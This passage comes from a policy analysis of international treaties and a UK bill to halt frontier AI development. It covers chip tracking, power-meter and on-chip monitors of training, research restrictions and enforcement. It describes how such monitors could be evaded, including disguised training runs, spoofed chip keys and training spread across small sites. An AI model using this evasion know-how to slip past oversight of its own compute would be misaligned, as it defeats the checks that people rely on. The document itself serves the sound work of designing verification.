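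In a deadlock, Finke's proposal also favours governments that want to resume development, since they could reject every condition and wait for the five years to run out. MIRI's favours those that want to keep the ban, because any of them could veto every increase indefinitely. MIRI's rule is safer if resuming too early could be fatal, but Finke's would be easier for governments to sign. Scher and colleagues object that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk and still be too short.

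Finke would let a member leave the treaty with four months' notice, while MIRI would require twelve. Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building a frontier data centre, and the fastest anyone has built one is about four months. MIRI's longer period gives the remaining countries time to protect themselves by disarming the one that leaves. Finke would remove the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

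### Could the treaty body become a danger itself?

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would know where every large cluster was and could demand copies of models trained above 10²² operations. It could also adopt a monitoring method that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely. The technical body would have to pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A South Korean company might fear for its trade secrets, and its government might fear that the two powers would use the limits to hold back competitors. If South Korea complained, the same two powers would hear the case through the council.

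Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of the agreement for authoritarian purposes, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Under the agreement, nobody would have such a system, not even the treaty body. They also suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

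This is a good reply to anyone who prefers an unregulated race, but it is less effective against the Conditional treaty, which would put development under public oversight without giving two governments control over the world's AI chips. The American and Chinese vetoes would stop either country from taking over the treaty body on its own, but they wouldn't protect anyone else if the two worked together. An independent court could give other members some protection, especially if it could overturn an order to switch off chips.

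The objection is much stronger if the treaty body may build advanced AI itself. A draft by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ operations, up to a final limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵. The agency in the 2023 treaty would research powerful AI and also decide when to lift the cap, so it would judge whether its own work was safe enough to continue. The Conditional treaty does not exempt an international laboratory.

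MIRI's draft creates no such laboratory, but MIRI lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the ban. Finke warns that a successful project of this kind could become powerful compared with any single member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it. If the treaty required the project before the ban could end, a country whose participation was essential could keep the ban in force by refusing to join.

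## Checking for forbidden training runs

Governments will accept a limit on training only if they can check that others are keeping to it. Most verification plans start with the chips, which are easier to trace than a training run.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the job of checking for forbidden training runs into three tasks. These are steering new chips into supervised sites, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure supervised chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first if the computing threshold for a forbidden run is lowered.

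Later studies broadly agree with Scher and Thiergart that most of the methods need years of development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Those that depend on people need little preparation. A determined state could probably evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature.

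| Step | What it catches | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Chips that go missing between factory and data centre | Production figures and customers' orders | Registries soon, remote location checks in two to four years |
| Registering owners | Clusters that appear in sales records but not on a state's list | Who owns how much computing power | Under a year |
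| Gathering chips in declared sites | Owners who keep large numbers of chips elsewhere | Where an enemy could strike | Possible now, but moving small clusters takes time |
| Inspecting the sites | Chips that someone has added, removed or swapped | The capacity and layout of data centres, including military ones | Now |
| Checking what the chips do | Forbidden training on known chips | Possibly code, data and model weights | Mostly years away |

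### How long a forbidden run would take

MIRI's limit of 16 chips for unregistered clusters is measured in H100-equivalents, so it also covers other chips with the same total computing power. Scher and colleagues also count a cluster as too large if it has more memory than 16 H100s, and treat chips in separate buildings as one cluster if a fast enough link connects them.

At 40 per cent of an H100's 10¹⁵ operations a second, the sum is:

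time in seconds = operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

| Chips | 10²² operations (approval needed above this) | 10²³ (limit on further training of an existing model) | 10²⁴ (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume that chips run at 50 per cent of their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast as 16-bit. Under these assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 would take 12 days.

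The limit of 16 chips works reasonably well against new models, because few people would wait years for one training run. It works less well against upgrades to existing models, since 16 unregistered chips could exceed the computing limit for upgrades in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit might have to come down to eight.

A thousand chips, which cost roughly $31 million in 2025, could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than a month, so inspectors would have to find the training run before then. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare forbid training only above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 1,000 chips about 79 years. This higher limit would give inspectors far more time, but it would also permit much more capable models.

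Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance, but they considered only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand chips running for three months would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 16 times MIRI's limit, so their view doesn't cover the smaller runs that MIRI wants to prevent.

### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is the most promising step because the supply chain is narrow. An AI chip needs a processor, usually made by TSMC, and fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. If a chip didn't arrive, they would know it was missing, but not where it had gone.

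MIRI's draft would require a factory that inspectors couldn't track to stop making AI chips. China has a small but growing chip industry, so the rule would have to apply there as well as in Taiwan. Chip companies would dislike showing inspectors their orders, which reveal how much each customer is buying and when.

After installation, chips could help confirm where they are. A server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. A cheat can only delay the answer, which would make the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running the servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

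The method's main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's key could use another machine to respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from the most capable states. But the method reveals only a rough location, which may make it easier for armed forces to accept.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. But it had located only about 15 per cent of the chips, partly because it looked only for large data centres.

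Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 chips in one place could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to stay hidden, so governments might have to offer compensation to get them to declare the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying chips outright or subsidising the electricity of owners who move them to a monitored site.

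Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

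Electricity records have the same limitation. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, by one estimate, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, so inspectors would have to visit some of those too.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can. But a site with only 1,000 H100-equivalents could break MIRI's limit in a month, so Scher and Thiergart are right to rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings.

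Scher and colleagues would register the biggest clusters first, with those above 10,000 H100-equivalents registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The deadlines closely match their estimates of how long clusters of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, so most clusters would come under supervision before they could finish a forbidden run. But the treaty text gives members only 120 days to register everything. Negotiators should put the staged deadlines in the text, because a state that missed an unrealistic deadline would breach the treaty even if it had hidden nothing.

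### Inspecting the declared sites

Counting chips requires no new technology. The owner declares the serial numbers, and inspectors check a random sample. If someone has secretly removed 1,000 chips from a site that declared 100,000, inspectors who check 300 of the declared serial numbers have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 16 chips had been removed, they would have to check about 17,000 for the same chance.

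Between visits, cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved or opened the equipment, much as they do in nuclear plants. Guards at the exits can check what leaves. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before a transfer. It treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could write off chips as faulty and use them elsewhere.

Inspectors could count chips without seeing any code, but they would still learn a good deal about a country's computing capacity. Military sites are harder to inspect, because the number of chips may itself be secret. Inspections would also give a state's rivals a list of places to bomb. Scher and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since a government is less likely to break the treaty if others could quickly disable its chips.

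### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. The most direct way is compute accounting, in which inspectors repeat some of the work in the operator's log. The operator saves copies of a model's weights at intervals. Inspectors choose a stretch of the log at random and repeat the calculation from one saved copy. If the result matches the next saved copy, the chips did the work recorded in that stretch.

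This gives inspectors detailed evidence, but they need access to code, data and weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues list building such centres as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code written to fool the check.

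*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster as evidence of how its chips were used. This would help with declared clusters but can't reveal undeclared ones.

Another method limits the speed of connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set of updates is about 140 gigabytes, so sending it over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take almost four hours. The same link could easily carry 100,000 words of text a second. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it uses mostly existing equipment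 and requires no access to code. However, it would interfere with permitted services that handle images or video.

The method suits a high limit on training better than MIRI's low one, because a single group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months without any outside connection. Developers are also learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. If that works for much larger models, a state could spread a forbidden run over many small sites despite slow links between them.

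### Reading the power supply

Power meters could reveal training without inspectors seeing any code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power use of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised the training in four ways. For three of the disguises, the software still detected at least 99 per cent of cases, although it had no earlier examples of the disguise being tested.

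Software that learns from examples of cheating may miss new kinds. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the power use of permitted work instead, and raising an alarm whenever later use looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one chip. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, usually within a few seconds. But if the recording was corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training without giving any warning. Inspectors would need to control the recording closely and regularly test the monitor by starting training themselves.

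The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Since a large run uses many chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise alarms at once, but nobody has shown how well that would work.

A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper. Chips in a training run typically calculate together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring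 caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training, and sometimes more than tripled it.

These results come from a simulation in which the main run used about nine tenths of the computing power, and the method treated small training runs, each using a little over 1 per cent, as background. A forbidden run on 1,000 of 100,000 chips would be about as small. The meter could therefore help enforce a limit on very large runs, but it would probably miss many of the runs that MIRI's draft forbids. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead uses power readings to calculate the most computing an operator could have hidden, whatever type of work it was.

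### Controls inside the chip

A chip that counted its own operations could give inspectors a more exact answer. The H100 already has such counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari describes one design that would give each chip up to 10,000 tiny security circuits with a limited allowance of computing. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop until a regulator renewed the allowance. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

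No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that the new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart describe a quicker alternative, a separate processor sealed in a tamper-proof box with an existing chip. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to chips already in use, but inspectors would have to find those chips first.

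Such controls could protect secrets well, because a chip might report only that it had stayed within its allowance. They are politically difficult because whoever renews the allowance can also shut down another country's AI. Some designs would require several governments to approve a renewal, which stops one of them from issuing permits alone but lets any government with a veto cut off the rest. A rule that chips keep running unless several governments vote to stop them would be easier to accept, but it would make it harder to stop anyone who cheated.

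### Forbidden work that looks like permitted work

Training a model is becoming harder to distinguish from running it. When developers post-train a model on practice problems, the chips spend much of their time running the model, as they would for a customer. A meter might detect the updates to the weights, but these would be a smaller part of the chips' activity.

Even a reliable test for training would not show what a model was being used for. One team of agents might be writing accounting software while another looked for better ways to train AI, and their power use could be almost identical. Someone would have to read the requests or the answers to tell them apart. AI companies already scan requests for signs of weapons work, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete that monitoring is. Giving foreign inspectors the same access would expose medical records, business plans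 and government papers. Under a treaty, the company's own software could search for forbidden research, and inspectors could test that software with their own requests.

### Britain's register of compute suppliers

Section 12 of ControlAI's draft bill would create a simpler, national version of this system. The minister could designate companies that produce, supply or control compute in the United Kingdom, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national total. The government would publish a list of the designated companies and review it at least once a year.

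Each designated company would keep a register of its customers' compute use, which officials could ask to see at any time. The company would also regularly report its total capacity and the share that went to each large customer. Failing to do so would carry the same civil penalty as failing to report a suspicion. Giving false information to conceal something could lead to two years in prison.

The register would work best for rented chips. Suppose a company rents 1,000 H100s for a month and says it is modelling the weather. The supplier's records would show that the company had enough computing power for 10²⁴ operations, and officials could ask for evidence of the weather model. If the company instead rented 100 chips from each of ten suppliers, it might not count as a large customer of any of them. Officials would have to combine the ten registers to see the total, so the bill should require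 suppliers to submit them in a common format.

A company that used its own chips would be harder to monitor. It could be designated because it controls compute, but it would have no customers to put in the register, so it might report only its total capacity. This could include the largest AI developers. The drafters could prevent this by requiring companies to record their own projects as they would a customer's.

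Section 12 also doesn't require chips' serial numbers or locations, which treaty inspectors would need. It allows officials to use the information only for their functions under the act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. Parliament would probably have to explicitly let officials share this information with an international body.

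## Checking for forbidden research

A limit on training compute gets weaker every time somebody finds a better way to train. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but research is much harder to check. One person with a few chips can work out a new method, and satellites and power meters probably won't detect that work. Governments also can't make a method secret again once someone has published it.

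### Why a limit on chips may not be enough

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

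Threefold may also be too low. In December 2025, MIRI's own governance team published an analysis of "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It suggested the rate might be 60-fold a year. If so, the requirement for a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would fall to 10²² in less than 14 months, instead of a little over four years at the threefold rate.

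Much of this research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep sixteen H100s without registering them, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers trying to advance frontier AI eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

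### What MIRI would restrict and how it would check

MIRI has narrowed its list of restricted research. An earlier version, *Article VIII* of If Anyone Builds It, covered any improvement in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November 2025 text covers only work that would materially advance progress towards ASI or make the treaty harder to verify.

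Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in contact with researchers in related fields, tells them what the limits are and penalises those who cross them. It would also take reports from people who accidentally discover a forbidden method. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they are employed, and place permanent auditors in former AI companies. In the earlier version on If Anyone Builds It, officials would also have monitored researchers' "whereabouts".

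The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. An AI treaty would put many researchers out of work, and paying them to do something else might achieve more than monitoring them.

Scher lists 28 ways to check for forbidden research. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects. For declared companies, he prefers software that reads their code and the requests they send to AI models, and alerts a person only when it finds something suspicious. Inspectors could also check each large training run on supervised chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still invent a method on hidden chips, but using it in a supervised data centre would risk exposure.

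Physical inspections are less useful here. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches might stop someone from removing a rack of chips, but not from deleting a file or sending it abroad.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

MIRI's plan is more practical if only a few people can do frontier research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications and estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They think the number of critical people is probably in the hundreds. They also cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget.

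Luan was describing people who could lead an enormous project, but far more people could have a useful idea. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, including an intern who would not have been on a list of the field's leaders. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing each of them once a year would mean almost 200 interviews a day.

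Most researchers would probably obey the law, though. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, efficiency would improve by about 12 per cent a year instead of tripling, and a hundredfold gain would take about 42 years. A treaty could then work despite some undetected cheating.

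### When AI systems do the research

That calculation assumes that people do most of the work. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this is changing quickly. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The central estimate is that progress is now twice as fast, and the team tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

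If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' output, because progress also depends on compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a roughly tenfold increase but says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes the code is as good as before. Both work at METR, and Kwa notes that some colleagues disagree with him.

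In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵, where labour includes work by AI and compute means the chips used for experiments. In this model, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles.

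AI that speeds up research could weaken a ban. Suppose labour and compute both fall to 10 per cent of their old levels, but AI then makes the remaining researchers ten times as productive. By the same formula, progress recovers to about 35 per cent of its old pace, and the hundredfold gain takes about 12 years instead of 42. A secret team would get that much help only if it had a very capable model and enough chips to run it. Even so, the number of human experts would become a poor guide to how much forbidden research is possible.

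AI that could do the research itself would also change what inspectors have to look for. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and compute, but would then need only compute. Inspectors couldn't detect such a project by interviewing researchers' former colleagues or noticing that researchers had changed jobs. But reading an AI system's work raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading a scientist's email.

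Scher suggests rules that could allow chips to run only approved models, or limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data. The second rule would make programming assistants worse and would not affect capable models that people have already downloaded.

METR's experience also shows how much access inspectors would need. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a treaty relied on companies to report when their AI could do research, inspectors might therefore find out too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards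 Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the assessment but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

### Protecting insiders

An employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders about a small project. MIRI's draft would protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith, cancel any secrecy agreement that forbids such reports, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret government project would bring in no fine to share, so a treaty would need a separate fund for rewards.

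A state could also stop its employees from reaching inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest having every employee visit the inspectors for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. This could work for an AI company with a few thousand staff, but they concede it would be especially impractical for TSMC, which has around 100,000.

Section 24 of the ControlAI draft would make retaliation against whistleblowers a crime and require the Home Secretary to set up anonymous channels for reporting to law enforcement. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would be immune from prosecution "under this Part". That means Part 4, but the offences of developing ASI and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported a forbidden project after working on it could therefore be immune from a charge of obstructing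 inspectors but still face one that carries life imprisonment. A court might read the clause more broadly, because the section that makes individuals liable for their employer's crimes is also in Part 4. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would remove the doubt.

### The British inspection and emergency powers

The ControlAI draft would give the Home Secretary four main powers over AI developers:

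| Power | When the minister can use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection (section 25) | The developer or supplier has monitoring or precaution duties, or the minister reasonably suspects a serious offence | None stated |
| Suspension notice (section 26) | The minister reasonably believes that a breach has happened or is likely, and that continuing could contribute to ASI | Set in the notice, with no maximum |
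| Preservation notice (section 27) | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the act | Set in the notice, with no maximum |
| Emergency direction (section 29) | A model's dangerous skills have reached or are approaching a level that threatens national security | Six months, renewable |

Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to two years.

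Inspectors wouldn't need a warrant. In most cases they wouldn't need to suspect anything either, because the precaution rules apply to AI developers in general. They could copy records, demand explanations and test any model. They could also forbid the developer to watch the tests or keep detailed results, which is sensible because a company that knew the questions could train its next model to pass.

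Secret tests are harder to defend in court. The minister could disclose only general conclusions, but a defendant facing life imprisonment would need to know how the inspectors got their results. Compelled explanations raise a similar problem. In Saunders v United Kingdom (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors violated the businessman Ernest Saunders's right to a fair trial by using answers that inspectors had forced him to give. The draft should bar prosecutors from using compelled answers against the person who gave them.

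Private homes are exempt from these inspections. The exemption protects privacy, but a researcher can run experiments from a laptop at home on chips rented elsewhere. Police could still search a home with a magistrate's warrant if they had grounds to suspect a serious crime.

A preservation notice would be valuable because someone can erase the record of an experiment in seconds. An emergency direction would let the minister act without accusing anyone of a breach. For example, if a company found that its new model could break into most practice networks, the minister could order the company to take the model offline. The minister would have to consider milder measures first and explain any renewal of the direction to Parliament.

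The ordinary suspension notice has fewer safeguards than the emergency power. It has no time limit, and the minister doesn't have to justify it to Parliament. The draft provides no appeal against either. A company could seek judicial review, but the judges would mainly ask whether the minister had acted lawfully and rationally, rather than decide whether the model was dangerous. An appeal heard by a specialist tribunal within a couple of weeks would be fairer, and the suspension could stay in force until then.

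### Sorting the borderline cases

Safety research often makes models more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the approach to build ChatGPT. Under the ControlAI draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill would not be excused even if its purpose was safety. Exempting anything called safety research would be too generous, since every company would use the label.

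Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can lead to better model designs, even though it looks safer because it usually leaves the model unchanged. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, and a team led from Stanford soon used a test based on them to design a different kind of model that generated text faster. A regulator could leave interpretability research generally unrestricted but ask researchers to report results that point to a better design.

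Efficiency research that makes training cheaper is the clearest target. Research that makes a finished model cheaper to run is harder to classify, because it lowers a hospital's costs but also lets a secret project run more copies of the model as AI researchers on the same chips. MIRI's November text mentions only the resources needed to develop AI. Its earlier definitions, in *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It*, also left out methods that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. That exclusion spares ordinary users, but it might also exempt software that organises many copies of a model into a research team.

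A workable rule would depend on what a result lets other people do, whatever the researcher's motive. Officials could ask whether the result would let someone train a clearly more capable general-purpose model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with much less. Researchers can often measure this in a small experiment, although some methods behave differently at a larger scale. Work with no such effect would be unrestricted, work with a possible effect would have to be registered, and only a large, demonstrated effect would justify a ban on further work.

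Under MIRI's draft, a research division with a representative from each member would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their plans in advance, much as medical researchers register clinical trials, but he admits the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Advance rulings that bind prosecutors would therefore be as useful for research as for training runs, provided a national agency issued them within a fixed time and took advice from scientists who don't work for AI companies.

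Publication needs a separate decision, because a result that is harmless in one laboratory may help thousands of others. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers submit papers for review before publishing them. The US government already has a comparable power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. It has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Such a review could delay a discovery, but could not prevent someone in another country from making it independently.

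### The surveillance objection

The civil-liberties objection is serious even if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes. Governments would monitor thousands of people, most of whom had broken no law, because of what they know. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations and lie detectors, although he notes that research has not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Foreign interviewers add another danger, because a Chinese dissident working in California might have to answer questions from Chinese officials while her parents still lived in China. An American official in the room could not protect her parents.

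Prosecutors might also choose their targets unfairly. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, which was meant to catch economic spies but led to charges against several academics over undisclosed links with China. A judge acquitted one of them, the engineer Anming Hu, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against another, Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the next month. A research ban with categories that officials can change would give prosecutors more room to choose whom to charge, in a field where many leading American researchers were born in China.

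Science would also suffer, because outsiders find errors in published work and independent safety researchers need to know how models are made. If only companies and inspectors could see the best methods, the public would find it harder to check what either claimed.

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He replies that protecting whistleblowers is hardly invasive, and that automated reviews could keep most information away from human inspectors. Section 37 of the ControlAI draft contains one useful safeguard. It extends the limit on the use of compute records to everything that inspectors collect, so officials couldn't pass a scientist's records to the tax or immigration authorities for other purposes. The law could also require a judge's approval before officials monitor an individual, and make the power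 expire unless legislators renew it.

Narrower rules would avoid much of the problem. Tadepalli favours limits on the compute that companies use for research, which inspectors could check without following individuals. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. A rule against handing large research programmes to AI would apply to a few companies and would not restrict what lecturers teach.

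Governments could also let people study and publish what they like, but forbid the use of new methods in large training runs without approval. Inspectors would check data centres instead of scientists. This would protect open science far better than MIRI's draft, but anyone with hidden chips could still use the published methods. Governments would therefore have to lower the number of chips people could keep without supervision as the methods improved.

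## Responding to a state that breaks the treaty or stays outside it

When inspectors report a hidden data centre, other governments have to decide how to respond, and they may have little time. Suppose a country outside the treaty is installing 50,000 H100-equivalents in a disused aluminium smelter. The chips would have cost about $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. They would draw about 50 megawatts, so satellite images would probably show the cooling equipment. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

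At that rate the country would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours. A run of 10²⁵ would take six days, 10²⁶ about two months and 10²⁷ about 19 months. Developers have already far exceeded MIRI's limit without a catastrophe. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a two-month run started two years from now would achieve as much as 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations do today.

| Response | Who may lawfully order it | Time to order it | Time to have an effect |
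|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member | Hours | Days, if the state answers honestly |
| Exposure | Any government | Hours | Weeks to years |
| Loss of treaty benefits | The members, as the treaty provides | None, if automatic | Months to years |
| Export controls | Each exporting country | Days to weeks | Years, if the chips have already arrived |
| Sanctions | The UN Security Council for all states, or a government for its own companies | Days to months | Years |
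| Sabotage | Doubtful without the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence | Months or years of preparation | Hours to months |
| Military force | The Security Council, or a state defending itself against an armed attack | Hours, once forces are ready | Immediate |

### Talking and going public

Under MIRI's draft, a member that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the ten allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI. But a member running 50,000 chips could exceed the limit before it had to acknowledge the complaint, and a non-member would not have to reply at all.

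Consultation works best when the suspicion rests on a misunderstanding, because a state that has broken the treaty can deny it for years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the breach only in 1989.

Publicity can work faster. In August 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this by satellite, and Western governments protested. Within about three weeks South Africa promised not to test, but it then built six bombs in secret.

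### Cutting off trade

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for penalising countries that stay outside a treaty. Its members had to stop importing CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, from non-members by January 1990. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and banned imports from them of refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs. A manufacturer therefore gained little by moving to a country outside the treaty.

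South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. China and India joined at about the same time, after the members had set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every UN member had joined, though it is hard to separate the effect of the trade limits from that of the fund.

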